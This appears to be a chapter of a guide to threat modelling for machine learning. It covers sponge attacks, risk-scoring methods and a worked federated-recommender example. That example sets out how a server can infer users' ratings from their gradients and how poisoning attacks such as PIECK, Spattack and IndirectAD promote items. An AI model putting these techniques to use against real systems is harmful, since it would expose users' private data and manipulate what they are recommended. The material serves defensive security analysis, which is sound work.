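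Tampering usually fits the hospitals better than evasion as the threat to the integrity of predictions, because an intruder who can write to the image archive can probably also reach the records where the results go. Evasion fits a public image API better, because any user can submit an altered picture but few people can alter someone else's answer.

### Inputs that are slow to process

An attacker can overwhelm a service with fewer requests than ordinary flooding needs by designing each one to take as much computation as possible. Vassilev and colleagues call this an energy-latency attack and note that it requires only the ability to query the model.

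Suppose a service can process 100 ordinary requests a second. If every request took ten times as long, it could process only 10. If only a share $f$ of the requests are slow, the capacity is

$$\frac{100}{1 + 9f}$$

requests a second, so making one request in ten slow reduces it to about 53.

The attacker needs even fewer slow requests when the service is busy. If honest users send 80 requests a second, the service has room for 20 more ordinary requests but only two slow ones. If the attacker sends five slow requests a second, the service receives 130 requests' worth of work every second and can do 100. The queue grows by 0.3 seconds each second, and after a minute a new request waits 18 seconds. The attacker might never exceed a limit on the number of requests.

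#### Which models are exposed

The risk depends on how much an input can change the amount of computation.

| Kind of model | What the attacker increases | Useful limit |
|---|---|---|
| Language, translation and speech models | The number of tokens the model reads or writes | A maximum length for inputs and answers |
| Early-exit models | The number of layers the input passes through | Enough capacity for every input to use all layers |
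| Object detectors | The number of possible objects the software has to compare | A maximum number of candidates |
| Ordinary image classifiers | Very little on most hardware | A maximum image size, checked before opening the file |

Models that write text are the most exposed to sponge examples, which are inputs designed to increase the time and energy a model uses, because each new token requires another pass through the model. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) summarises the experiments that introduced sponge examples, where they increased the time and energy used by language models about 30-fold. One input to a commercial translation service raised its response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. A limit on output length helps only if it is close to the length of normal answers. If normal answers average 400 tokens and the limit is 4,000, an attacker can still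 make an answer ten times longer than average.

An early-exit model stops once its confidence in a prediction passes a threshold, so easy inputs use only a few layers. An attacker can send images that keep the confidence below that threshold. If a 12-layer model normally stops after four layers, this attack can at most triple the computation.

Object detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes and then compare them to remove duplicates. With 100 boxes there are 4,950 pairs to compare, and with 10,000 there are about 50 million. An attacker can therefore slow duplicate removal with an image that makes the detector propose boxes for thousands of faint objects, even though the network itself does the same amount of work.

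An ordinary image classifier performs the same operations on every picture of a given size. Some specialised processors save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes images that produce fewer zeros and cancel the saving. The attacker gains almost nothing on hardware that doesn't skip zeros. The program that opens the image file may be a better target, because a small compressed file can expand to 20,000 × 20,000 pixels and take up 1.2 GB of memory before the program shrinks it for the model.

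An attacker can also introduce the slowdown during training. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, showed that an attacker who controls a few model updates, as a malicious federated client might, can make the finished model use more time and energy on every input. Under the filing rule, this attack belongs to the integrity of gradients, with slow predictions as the final harm. The attack cancels the savings that some hardware gets from skipping zeros, which an accuracy test may not detect. An operator who relies on such hardware should measure the time and energy per prediction before releasing each new version of the model.

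## Ranking the twelve cells and checking the result

A finished grid can hold twelve attacks, and few organisations have the resources to deal with all of them at once, so the analyst ranks them by how likely each is in the coming year and how much harm it would do.

### Likelihood and impact

The record for each cell already contains most of what the analyst needs. The trust boundary usually matters most for likelihood, because it determines how many people could attempt the attack. Anyone on the internet can query a public service, but only three hospitals can send updates to the university's server. The skill and access required narrow the group further.

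The grade of evidence mostly affects how sure the analyst can be of an attack's likelihood. An attack known only from laboratories should get a wide range of likelihoods, which may still include high ones.

To rate impact, the analyst asks who would be harmed, how far the harm would spread, and how long it would take to notice and undo. Bitton and colleagues point out that standard risk tools treat a training-data file like any other file, although altering it can affect the model's decisions far beyond the machine that stores it. They extended MulVAL, a program that traces chains of attack steps through a network, to trace the harm through the model as well.

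Delay can matter as much as spread. If a tampered model causes ten wrong diagnoses a week at a hospital, it will cause about 11 if the hospital replaces it after eight days and about 260 if replacement takes six months.

Here are the answers for two attacks on the three-hospital system:

| Question | Hospital A claims too many images | A criminal encrypts hospital A's image archive |
|---|---|---|
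| Which boundary does the attacker cross? | From hospital A to the university's server, open to three hospitals | From the internet into hospital A, open to any criminal who finds a way in |
| What skill and access does it need? | The ability to change one number | An ordinary break-in |
| What is the evidence? | Laboratory at best | Real incidents at other hospitals |
| Who is harmed? | Patients at B and C | Patients at A |
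| How far does the harm spread? | To every copy of the model | To hospital A, and to the training run while A is absent |
| How long to notice and undo? | Possibly months, then retraining | Noticed at once, then days or weeks to restore |

The second attack looks more likely, but the first could do harm for much longer before anyone noticed. The analyst needs a way to combine the answers to decide which attack ranks higher.

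### Multiplying ordinal scores

The most common method is to rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two ratings or look them up in a coloured table called a risk matrix. These ratings are ordinal, which means they give only an order, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. As Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, multiplication has no meaning on such a scale. It looks reasonable only because numbers have replaced words such as "high" and "moderate".

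Suppose a company faces a 30% chance each year of an outage that would cost 200,000 dollars, and a 1% chance of a theft of its model's weights that would cost 10 million dollars. The company's likelihood scale rates chances of up to 1% as 1 and chances between 10% and 50% as 3. Its impact scale rates losses between 100,000 and 1 million dollars as 2 and losses of 10 million dollars or more as 5.

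| | Outage | Theft of weights | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Outage |
| The same ranks numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 16 = 16 | Theft |
| Chance times cost, in dollars a year | 60,000 | 100,000 | Theft |

Both sets of numbers put the ranks in the same order, so neither is more correct, yet they lead to opposite answers. The scale also hides differences within a band. Chances of 1% and 0.01% both score 1, although the first is a hundred times the second.

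Using a matrix doesn't avoid the problem. Krisper repeats an example that uses a matrix from a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, and the small spill gets a lower severity rating, so the matrix ranks the first machine below the second. But the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

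An analyst who wants to keep a simple scale can make each step on both scales represent ten times as much as the one before. Adding the scores then corresponds to multiplying the real quantities. The result is still coarse, because each score covers a tenfold range and the total covers a hundredfold range. Two attacks whose totals differ by one point could be in either order.

### Published scoring schemes

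Published schemes save the analyst from inventing a scale. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. The score depends, for example, on whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, and on whether the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability are high, low or nil. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) report in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* that FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, says it measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes its own scoring system, criticises CVSS because it cannot account for risks specific to AI.

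The choice of scheme can change the result. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats to language-model systems with CVSS 3.1 and with a risk-rating method from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The OWASP method rated six threats as critical, while CVSS rated none as critical. Many threats also tied, so the ratings give little help in choosing between them.

#### A scheme for AI agents

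OWASP also publishes a newer scheme, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), for AI systems that take actions on their own. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the CVSS score $B$ and raises it according to what the agent can do:

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(B + (10 - B)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right)\times M$$

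$F$ is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, each of which scores 0, 0.5 or 1. $T$ runs from 0.5 for a theoretical attack to 1 for one that criminals already use. $M$ runs from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but with $F$ at 6.5, $T$ at 0.97 and $M$ at 1, the final score is 7.1.

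OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, that users should not average them, and that 9.4 and 9.7 are equivalent for setting priorities. Its ten examples all score between 7.1 and 10.0, and seven are critical. An organisation with ten such findings would still have to decide which to fix first.

Scores from different versions aren't comparable either. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, used version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score with the score for the agent's abilities. In one case, a CVSS score of 8.9 became 6.3, a medium risk. Under version 0.8, the same flaw would score at least 8.9 before any credit for defences.

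The scheme adds little for a training cluster. A program that averages gradients has no tools, goals or conversations, so most of the ten factors are zero and the result is close to the ordinary CVSS score.

#### A scheme for attacks on machine learning

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) matches the grid more closely. The system's owner chooses a type of attacker and answers a questionnaire about what that attacker can access. The software then multiplies three quantities for each attack: how feasible it is in this system, how often it succeeded in published experiments on similar systems, and how much harm it would do.

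The questionnaire is useful on its own because the owner has to consider access before technique. The scores need more care. The software rescales feasibility so that the most feasible attack in any system gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0, even if all of them are hard. The success rates come from academic papers, so they reflect the favourable conditions that many laboratory tests give attackers. A language model extracted the rates, and when the researchers manually checked 50 records, the average accuracy score was 0.8.

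The formula for harm also appears to contain a misprint. It subtracts each severity from one and multiplies the results, so a severity of 0.9 contributes a factor of 0.1 and a severity of 0.1 contributes a factor of 0.9. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite behaviour, so anyone implementing the method from the paper should correct the formula first.

### Expected yearly loss

The third way to combine likelihood and impact is to estimate both in real units and multiply them. Multiplying is valid here because a 2% likelihood is twice a 1% likelihood, and a $2 million loss is twice a $1 million loss.

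In the earlier example, the outage has an expected loss of 30% × 200,000 = 60,000 dollars a year and the theft has an expected loss of 1% × 10 million = 100,000 dollars, so the theft ranks first. The order reverses if the chance of theft is below 0.6%, the point at which the two losses are equal. At 0.4%, for example, the expected loss from theft is 40,000 dollars.

Ten years without a theft would give the company almost no help in deciding which figure is right. The probability of going that long without one is 90% if the yearly chance of theft is 1%, and 96% if it is 0.4%.

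The analyst should report the range of expected loss as well as the rank. If the chance of an outage is between 15% and 45%, its expected loss is between $30,000 and $90,000. If the chance of theft is between 0.2% and 2%, its expected loss is between $20,000 and $200,000. The analyst should also state that theft ranks first if its chance is above about 0.6%. Managers can then debate that figure, which is easier than debating whether a risk is a 3 or a 4.

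When the costs are uncertain too, multiplying the low estimates together and the high estimates together gives too wide a range, because the extremes rarely coincide. Simulation handles this better. In von der Assen and colleagues' ThreatFinderAI tool, experts give low and high estimates for the number of incidents and the loss from each, along with their confidence. The software draws 100,000 random combinations and shows how often the total loss exceeds any given amount.

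The tool also displays three summary figures, at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles, and labels the middle one, the median, "expected". The median can be badly misleading for rare events. The theft doesn't happen in 99 years out of 100, so all three figures for a single year would be zero. The analyst should use the average to compare attacks and show the loss in a bad year next to it, because a company that could survive an outage every year might not survive one loss of 10 million dollars.

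Krisper recommends abandoning risk matrices in favour of methods like this. The inputs are still guesses, and von der Assen and colleagues accept that nobody can prove such estimates correct while data on AI risks is so scarce. But a guess in dollars at least has a definite meaning, so later events can show that it was wrong. A reasonable compromise is to sort the twelve cells roughly into high, medium and low, then estimate losses for the high group and for any cell that is hard to place. Harm to patients should have its own column, in numbers of people, because a single total in dollars doesn't show what value the analyst put on an injury.

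### Boundaries shared by several cells

One control at a busy boundary may protect several cells, so the cell with the greatest expected loss isn't always the best place to spend money.

In the hospital system, the software company's training program runs inside every hospital. A malicious version could copy X-rays, change labels, alter the weights or send false updates. Suppose attacks by this route have expected losses of 45,000, 40,000, 30,000 and 25,000 dollars a year in these four cells, or 140,000 in total. The hospitals could refuse to run any new version until an independent reviewer has signed it. If that halves the risk, it reduces the expected loss by 70,000 dollars a year.

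The worst cell might be the encryption of an image archive, with a loss of $100,000 a year. Better backups that halved this loss would save $50,000 a year. If the reviewer costs the same as the backups, the hospitals should pay for the reviewer first, even though none of the four cells it protects ranks at the top.

This calculation needs money or some other real unit, because a sum of ordinal scores would be meaningless. The analyst should include only the losses that come through the shared boundary, since the reviewer does nothing about an employee who changes labels by hand. If one malicious version would do all four kinds of damage at once, the analyst should estimate the cost of the whole incident instead of adding up four separate costs, because the hospitals would pay for only one investigation.

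Some controls make another cell worse, as secure aggregation does for the integrity of gradients, and the analyst should subtract that.

### Who decides what is tolerable

A ranking shows which risk is greatest, but not whether it is acceptable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology declines to set a tolerable level of risk. Shapira and colleagues note that its guidelines on attacks against machine learning also leave priorities to the system's owners. OWASP leaves system owners and business stakeholders to define acceptable risk.

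The analyst should therefore not make this decision alone. In a company, it belongs to a named senior manager who controls the budget and will answer for the loss. The decision is harder in a federated system because no one owns all of it. The university can accept the risk of losing its own server, but not a risk to hospital C's patients. Each hospital has to set a limit for its own patients, within the law, and the agreement between the hospitals should say what happens if one of them finds the risk too high.

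It is best to set the limit before anyone sees the ranking. Otherwise, people will be strongly tempted to choose one that every existing risk already meets.

### Checking the finished model

The first check is whether each row has an attacker, a boundary and a source of evidence. "Hackers poison the model" has none of the three. A row marked "not exposed" should instead have the reason for that marking and the condition for reopening it.

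#### A second analyst

A second person should then fill in the grid from the same diagram without seeing the first version. Exact agreement on scores is too much to expect. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they were inconsistent in judging where an attacker has to be, whether a victim has to act, and whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component. When 59 of these users rated the same flaws again nine months later, 68% gave different severity ratings than before.

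The inconsistency had more to do with the questions than with the experience of the people answering them, so clearer definitions should help more than a more senior analyst. For example, "high impact" could be defined as "more than 100 patients receive a wrong diagnosis".

The two analysts should compare attackers and boundaries before they compare scores. If both name the same attacker at the same boundary but disagree about the likelihood, they can record a wider range. If one names the university and the other names an outside intruder, they probably disagree about who the system has to defend against, and they need to settle that first.

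#### Tests for the top cells

The analyst should test the highest-ranked attacks on a separate copy of the system, with its owners' permission. Before each test, the analyst should write down which result would change the attack's score.

| Cell | Test | Result that would lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of gradients | Send an update with a false image count to a test server | The server rejects the count or limits its effect |
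| Availability of training data | Restore the archive to an empty machine from backup alone | The restored archive is complete, and ready sooner than the estimate assumed |
| Confidentiality of training data | Run a membership inference attack on records known to be in or out of the training set | The attack finds hardly more members than false positives |
| Availability of predictions | Send slow inputs to a test server under normal load | Honest users' requests still finish on time |

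A failed attack counts for less than a successful one, because a real attacker may have a better version.

#### When to revise the model

OWASP recommends reassessing after a significant change in the system or in known threats, and at regular intervals such as every quarter or year. It also advises looking at how components interact, since two changes that are harmless on their own can create a risk together.

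These triggers work best when they are specific and point to particular cells. For the hospitals, the list might include:

- a fourth hospital joins, or one leaves (all the gradient cells, and the availability of training data)
- the server starts to apply updates as they arrive (confidentiality of gradients)
- doctors' corrections begin to feed into the training set (integrity of training data)
- someone switches off or loosens a defence (every cell that lists it)
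- researchers or criminals carry out an attack that the model graded as laboratory only (the cell concerned)

Someone has to be responsible for watching for these events, and the list should also be part of the process for approving changes.

### Signs of a poor model

Twelve equal scores suggest that the analyst hasn't made any decisions. Sometimes the scoring scheme causes the tie, as with OWASP's ten examples, and estimates in dollars may help rank the cells. If they don't, the analyst should say that the evidence doesn't support a ranking and choose controls by cost and by how many cells each one protects.

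A grid that contains only laboratory attacks has usually been filled in from research papers, and it will omit stolen passwords, deleted files and careless suppliers. The papers also cover security properties unevenly. In the collection that Shapira and colleagues assembled, over 80% of the records concern integrity and only 4% concern availability.

The result is also suspect if every attacker is an outsider. Participants usually have the most access to a distributed system, and they may have been left out only because nobody wanted to name a partner. Scores as precise as 7.43 are another warning sign, unless the analyst can explain what would have made the score 7.42.

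## Worked example: a federated recommender

A recommender predicts which items a person will like from what that person and others have chosen before. In this example, a million people use an app that suggests films. They watch the films on other companies' services and record in the app what they have watched. The catalogue has 10,000 films, and the average user has watched 100 of them.

The model gives each film and each user an embedding, a short list of numbers that describes the film's character or the user's taste. In matrix factorisation, the simplest kind of recommender, the predicted score is the dot product of the two lists. A user with embedding (1, 2) and a film with embedding (1, 1) get a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. A neural recommender replaces the dot product with a small network whose weights all users share.

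Mi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems*, describe the usual federated procedure. For this app, a round works as follows:

1. The server picks 1,000 phones at random and sends them the table of item embeddings.
2. Each phone trains on the films its owner has watched and on an equal number of unwatched films, chosen at random. Without these fillers, the model could learn to give every film a high score.
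3. The phone adjusts its owner's user embedding, which never leaves the phone.
4. The phone sends the server its updates to the item embeddings, and the server combines them.

After training, each phone ranks the films itself, so the server never computes anyone's recommendations.

### The boundaries and the grid

The main trust boundary runs between each phone and the company's server, but the diagram needs three more crossings. New accounts enter through the sign-up page, where one person can pose as many users. New versions of the app reach every phone through the release process, and the app can read everything the federated design keeps on the phone. Phones also download film posters from an image server, which is easy to leave off the diagram because it has nothing to do with training.

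The ratings below are judgements for this imaginary company. Likelihood is high if it is above 20% a year and low if it is below 2%. Harm is high if an attack exposes most users' viewing histories or changes most users' recommendations. Harm is medium if the attack exposes less sensitive information or changes recommendations for at least 1% of users, and low if the attack does less than that or is easy to reverse.

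| Cell | Attacker, entry point and attack | Evidence | Likelihood | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, confidentiality | The maker of a software library inside the app adds code that uploads viewing histories | Real incidents in other systems | Medium | High |
| Training data, integrity | A film's promoter opens ordinary accounts and records false viewing | Laboratory | High | Medium |
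| Training data, availability | An intruder in the release process ships a version that erases histories, of which there is no central copy | None found | Low | High |
| Weights, confidentiality | A rival installs the app and keeps the item embeddings | Follows from the design | High | Low |
| Weights, integrity | An intruder on the server edits item embeddings before they go out | None found | Low | High |
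| Weights, availability | A criminal encrypts the server, but phones still have the last table | Real incidents in other systems | Medium | Low |
| Gradients, confidentiality | Company staff, or a thief who takes the server's logs, read individual phones' updates | Laboratory | High | High |
| Gradients, integrity | A promoter runs altered copies of the app on many accounts | Laboratory | Medium | High |
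| Gradients, availability | Fake phones join rounds and never answer | Follows from the design | Low | Low |
| Predictions, confidentiality | The image server records which posters each phone downloads, and so most of its list | Follows from the design | High | Medium |
| Predictions, integrity | Malware on a phone changes the list its owner sees | None found | Low | Low |
| Predictions, availability | Not exposed to remote flooding, because each phone ranks films for itself. Reopen if ranking moves to a server | – | – | – |

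Membership inference ranks second among the threats to the confidentiality of training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is hard for an outsider who sees only a user's recommendations. Popular films appear on many users' lists whether or not the model trained on their data, and two users with similar tastes can get similar lists even if the model trained on data from only one of them.

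### What one phone's update reveals

The non-zero entries in a phone's update reveal which films it trained on, just as they reveal words in the phone-keyboard example. *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this leak. The fillers partly hide which films the user has watched. On average, a phone sends updates for 200 films, of which the user has watched 100, so each film in the update has a 50% chance of having been watched, compared with 1% for a film picked at random from the catalogue.

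In matrix factorisation, the server can do much better than 50%. After one training step, the update to a film's embedding is the user embedding multiplied by the prediction error and a step size. The correct score is 1 for a watched film and 0 for a filler. If the predictions lie between those values, the error is positive for every watched film and negative for every filler. The updates for the two groups point in exactly opposite directions, so the server can separate them. The group with more popular films is almost certainly the watched one, because the phone chose the fillers at random.

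A neural model doesn't follow this exact rule, but the server may still be able to find the fillers by comparing updates. If the phone picks new fillers for each update, an unwatched film has about a 1% chance of being chosen each time. Two updates will then share all 100 watched films but only about one of the 9,900 unwatched films. A phone should therefore choose its fillers once and keep them.

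#### Recovering star ratings

Some recommenders predict star ratings instead of whether a user has watched a film. Sun and colleagues report that a server can work out a user's ratings from the gradients of two consecutive rounds.

Suppose the user embedding is (1, 2), and the phone trains on two films:

| | Item embedding | Predicted stars | Actual stars | Error | Update sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
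| Film A | (1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 2 | (2, 4) |
| Film B | (2, 1) | 4 | 3 | −1 | (−1, −2) |

The server knows the item embeddings and sees the updates. Both updates lie along the direction (1, 2), so the user embedding must be $s \times (1, 2)$ for some unknown number $s$. The errors are then $2/s$ and $-1/s$, and adding them to the predictions gives the ratings:

$$r_A = 3s + \frac{2}{s}, \qquad r_B = 4s - \frac{1}{s}$$

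Only $s$ is missing, and the second round supplies it. After the first round, the phone adjusts its user embedding by adding each film's embedding times its error, scaled by a step size that the server set, say 0.1. The new user embedding is

$$\left(s,\; 2s + \frac{0.1}{s}\right)$$

Every update in the second round lies along this new direction, so its second number divided by its first is $2 + 0.1/s^2$. The server observes 2.1, which means $s$ is 1 or −1. A value of −1 would make the ratings negative, so $s$ is 1 and the ratings are 5 and 3.

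This is much easier than reconstructing a photograph from a gradient, since the server needs only a few lines of algebra. The two rounds don't have to be consecutive if the phone doesn't change its user embedding in between. With whole-star ratings, one round can be enough. In this example, 1 is the only value of $s$ that makes both ratings whole numbers from one to five.

The calculation assumes exact gradients, a single training step and no extra terms in the training rule. Several local steps would make the result less exact, but the updates would still point roughly along the user embedding.

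The updates can also reveal facts that the user never entered. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Yuan and Yin, 2022) presents an attack that infers users' age and gender from the parameters their devices upload. The attack did clearly better than random guessing on two film-rating datasets and three kinds of recommender.

The company can collect this information without targeting anyone. At ten rounds a day, about 97% of phones would take part at least once in a year and 88% at least twice. If the server keeps its logs, a thief could steal almost everyone's updates at once.

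#### Hiding the updates

Sun and colleagues compare the main protections. Adding fillers takes little computing but loses some accuracy, and it leaves the gradients of the rated items unchanged, so the server can still work out the ratings. Homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add up numbers it can't read, keeps the accuracy but takes a lot of computing. In one such system, FedMF, every participant has to keep the decryption key secret from the server, so a single dishonest participant could reveal it.

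Secure aggregation is a natural choice for this app, but the amount of data each phone uploads depends on the size of the catalogue. To hide which films it trained on, a phone has to send a masked number for every entry in the table. With 64 four-byte numbers per film, that is 2.6 MB for 10,000 films, compared with about 50 KB for 200 films. For a shop with a million products, it would be 256 MB per phone per round.

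A large catalogue also weakens the protection. If 500 phones each pick 100 fillers from a million products, hardly any filler comes from more than one phone. When only one phone sends an update for a product, the sum is that phone's update. In matrix factorisation, all of a phone's updates lie along the same line, so the server could group these products by direction and recover anonymous lists of products, one per phone. The film app is safer, because even a film that nobody has watched gets about five updates from a group of 500 phones.

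Another approach is to add noise on the phone. In *Stronger Privacy for Federated Collaborative Filtering With Implicit Feedback* (2021), Minto, Haller and colleagues at the browser company Brave describe a system in which each phone picks a few entries of the item table at random and sends one noisy bit about each. With $\varepsilon = 1$ per report, the phone reports "up" 73% of the time for an entry at its maximum and 50% for an entry at zero. The phone chooses entries regardless of what its owner watched, so the choice reveals nothing. A proxy then removes the sender's address and mixes the reports with other people's.

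With 50,000 users and 5,000 films, a film held back from training reached the user's top ten up to 68% of the time. With about 75,000 users and 9,800 films, the figure was still above 50%. A phone that sends 50 reports with $\varepsilon = 1$ each has a total $\varepsilon$ of 50 for that round.

This design could make poisoning easier. If every phone in the film app sent 50 reports, an honest phone would send an average of 0.005 reports about any one film. A malicious phone could send all 50 about the same film and have as much influence on that film's results as 10,000 honest phones. The proxy would also hide the fact that all 50 came from one phone.

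### Promoting one film

A promoter who wants a film to appear on more people's lists needs to change only that film's embedding. Most honest phones never update it, so a few malicious phones contribute a large share of its updates.

Let $m$ be the malicious share of users and $p$ the chance that an honest user trains on the film. In a round with $n$ phones, about $nm$ malicious phones and $n(1-m)p$ honest ones send an update for it. The malicious share of those updates is therefore

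$$\frac{m}{(1-m)\,p + m}$$

For a film that nobody has watched, $p$ is about 1%, since honest phones train on it only as filler. If 5% of users are malicious, they send 0.05 / (0.0095 + 0.05) = 84% of the film's updates. If 0.1% are malicious, they send 9%. For a blockbuster that half of all users have watched, the same 5% of malicious users would send only about 10% of the updates.

The formula also gives the number of accounts an attacker needs. About 10,000 of the million honest phones train on the unwatched film, so 10,000 fake accounts would send half of the updates for that film.

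#### PIECK

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*, presented an attack called PIECK that uses only what every participant receives. The attacker compares the item embeddings from different rounds. Popular items get more updates and keep changing for longer, so the items that change most are probably the popular ones. PIECK then promotes its target in one of two ways:

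- It moves the target's embedding towards those of the popular items.
- It treats the popular items' embeddings as stand-ins for the hidden user embeddings, and raises the target's score for them. This works because training tends to give popular items and users similar embeddings.

The second version was stronger. On MovieLens-100K, a public set of 100,000 ratings from 943 people, with 5% malicious users, it raised the target's exposure in a matrix factorisation recommender from 0.23% to 93.39%. Exposure is the share of honest users, excluding those who had already interacted with the target, whose top ten included it. Recommendation accuracy didn't fall, so an operator watching only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

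The same test with different defences gave these results. The hit rate is the share of users whose top ten recommendations included a film held back from their own training data.

| Defence | Exposure, matrix factorisation | Hit rate, matrix factorisation | Exposure, neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.39% | 57.69% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 0.11% | 55.25% | 100% |
| Median | 0% | 54.93% | 100% |
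| Krum | 0% | 51.33% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 48.52% | 55.89% | 100% |
| PIECK's own defence | 0% | 55.89% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues' claim that the existing defences are ineffective holds for the neural model but not for matrix factorisation, where norm clipping, the median and Krum all stopped the attack. These defences lowered the hit rate by between two and six percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues' theoretical argument against the median also proves less than they claim. The median requires honest users to send most of a rare item's updates, and they show that this is impossible if half of all users are malicious. With 5% malicious users, it is possible if $p$, the chance that an honest user trains on the item, is above 5.3%. The average MovieLens-100K user rated 106 of 1,682 films, so an honest user trains on an unwatched film about 6.7% of the time. The attackers then send about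 44% of its updates.

PIECK's own defence adds two terms to the training rule on honest phones. One makes popular and unpopular items harder to tell apart, and the other keeps user embeddings away from those of popular items. The server doesn't need to inspect individual updates, so the company could combine this defence with secure aggregation.

#### Spattack

A promoter may prefer to reach only the people most likely to respond, such as older users for a health supplement. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does this. The attacker chooses a few items that the target group tends to like, then invents one set of user embeddings to match those items and another to represent everyone else. The malicious clients then raise the target item's score for the first set and lower it for the second.

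Yan and colleagues tested a neural recommender with far fewer malicious users than PIECK used: 0.1% on MovieLens-1M, a larger set of film ratings, and 0.2% on MovieLens-100K and a set of video-game records from Steam. Without a defence, the item appeared in the top five for everyone in the target group and about 4–6% of other users on all three datasets. Targeting was much less precise in the top ten, where the item appeared for 12% of other users on MovieLens-1M, 38% on MovieLens-100K and 58% on Steam.

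The median stopped the attack on both film datasets but not on Steam, and the poisoned-share formula helps explain why. The shares below assume that no honest user has interacted with the promoted item, and use each dataset's average number of items per user.

| Attack and dataset | Model | Malicious users | Their share of the item's updates | Exposure in the top ten with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
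| Spattack, MovieLens-1M | Neural | 0.1% | 2% | 0% of the target group |
| Spattack, MovieLens-100K | Neural | 0.2% | 3% | 0% of the target group |
| Spattack, Steam | Neural | 0.2% | 25% | 100% of the target group |
| PIECK, MovieLens-100K | Matrix factorisation | 5% | 44% | 0% of honest users |
| PIECK, MovieLens-100K | Neural | 5% | 44% | 100% of honest users |

The average Steam user had 31 of 5,134 games, so honest clients rarely trained on any particular one. The table also shows that an operator isn't necessarily safe when attackers send less than half of the updates for an item. Yan and colleagues found that the median stopped working once about 1% of users were malicious, which would be 18% of the updates for an unwatched film on MovieLens-1M. As in the hospital example, an attack can succeed with updates that fall within the range of honest ones.

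Even when the median works, it lowers the hit rate, from 7.85% to about 6.9% on MovieLens-1M. Yan and colleagues' hit rates are all much lower than PIECK's, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The defence designed for PIECK did not fully stop Spattack on any of the three datasets.

On MovieLens-100K, 0.2% of users is only about two accounts, and the target group had only seven members. In the published algorithm, the server also sends the model to every client in every round, whereas the film app picks one phone in a thousand. The results show that a few clients can control a rare item in a small system, but they don't show that 0.1% is enough in a system with a million users.

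### Fake viewers with the ordinary app

The promoter can also promote a film without altering the app, by opening accounts and using the genuine app to record false viewing. Under the filing rule, this is an attack on the integrity of training data, because the app correctly computes a gradient from false records.

A film that few people like is hard to promote directly. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) promotes it through a second "trigger" item that is easier to recommend. Fake users interact with both items, so the recommender learns to associate them, and the target film benefits from the trigger's popularity. The attacker needs some real viewing data to choose the trigger and design the fake histories, but doesn't need to know how the recommender works.

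Mao and colleagues tested the attack on centralised recommenders. Adding 0.1% fake users, or ten accounts, moved a book from Amazon's catalogue from nobody's top 20 to the top 20 of 1.14% of the targeted users. With five accounts, it reached 0.38%. The published percentages for this dataset are all multiples of one in 1,050, so these results probably represent 12 and four people. On MovieLens-1M, three fake accounts raised exposure from 5.36% to 6.51%, or from about 51 to 62 people out of 952. This increase is small enough that chance could explain some of it.

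The effect is far weaker than PIECK's, but the attack is harder to block. The company could require each phone to prove that it is running the genuine app, which would stop a simple version of PIECK or Spattack but not a person who enters false records. Federated training makes the attack harder to carry out in one respect: the company has no central dataset to publish or lose, so the promoter would have to rely on data from a similar service. Mao and colleagues expect the attack to transfer less well if the data comes from an unrelated service.

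They also point out that an attacker who uses only a few accounts still faces other obstacles, such as the cost of registering them and the platform's bot and fraud detection.

### Ranking the cells

The five cells with the highest ratings come out in this order:

| Rank | Cell | Reason for its place | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradients, confidentiality | The server already has the updates, reading them leaves no trace, and the logs cover almost everyone | Down with secure aggregation, or noise added on the phone |
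| 2 | Training data, confidentiality | One bad release could expose every history, and nobody can take back a leaked history | Down if the company removes outside libraries and has each release reviewed |
| 3 | Gradients, integrity | Strong laboratory results and a clear profit motive, but the company can restore an earlier item table | Up if accounts are free and easy to create; down with strict sign-up checks |
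| 4 | Training data, integrity | Needs no altered app, but reaches far fewer people | Up if phones have to prove that they run the genuine app, since promoters would switch to this route |
| 5 | Predictions, confidentiality | Happens by default, but reveals predicted tastes and not viewing histories | Down if phones fetch posters through a proxy |

The first two rank almost equally. The company should fix the poster leak early despite its low rank, because it affects every user and a proxy costs little.

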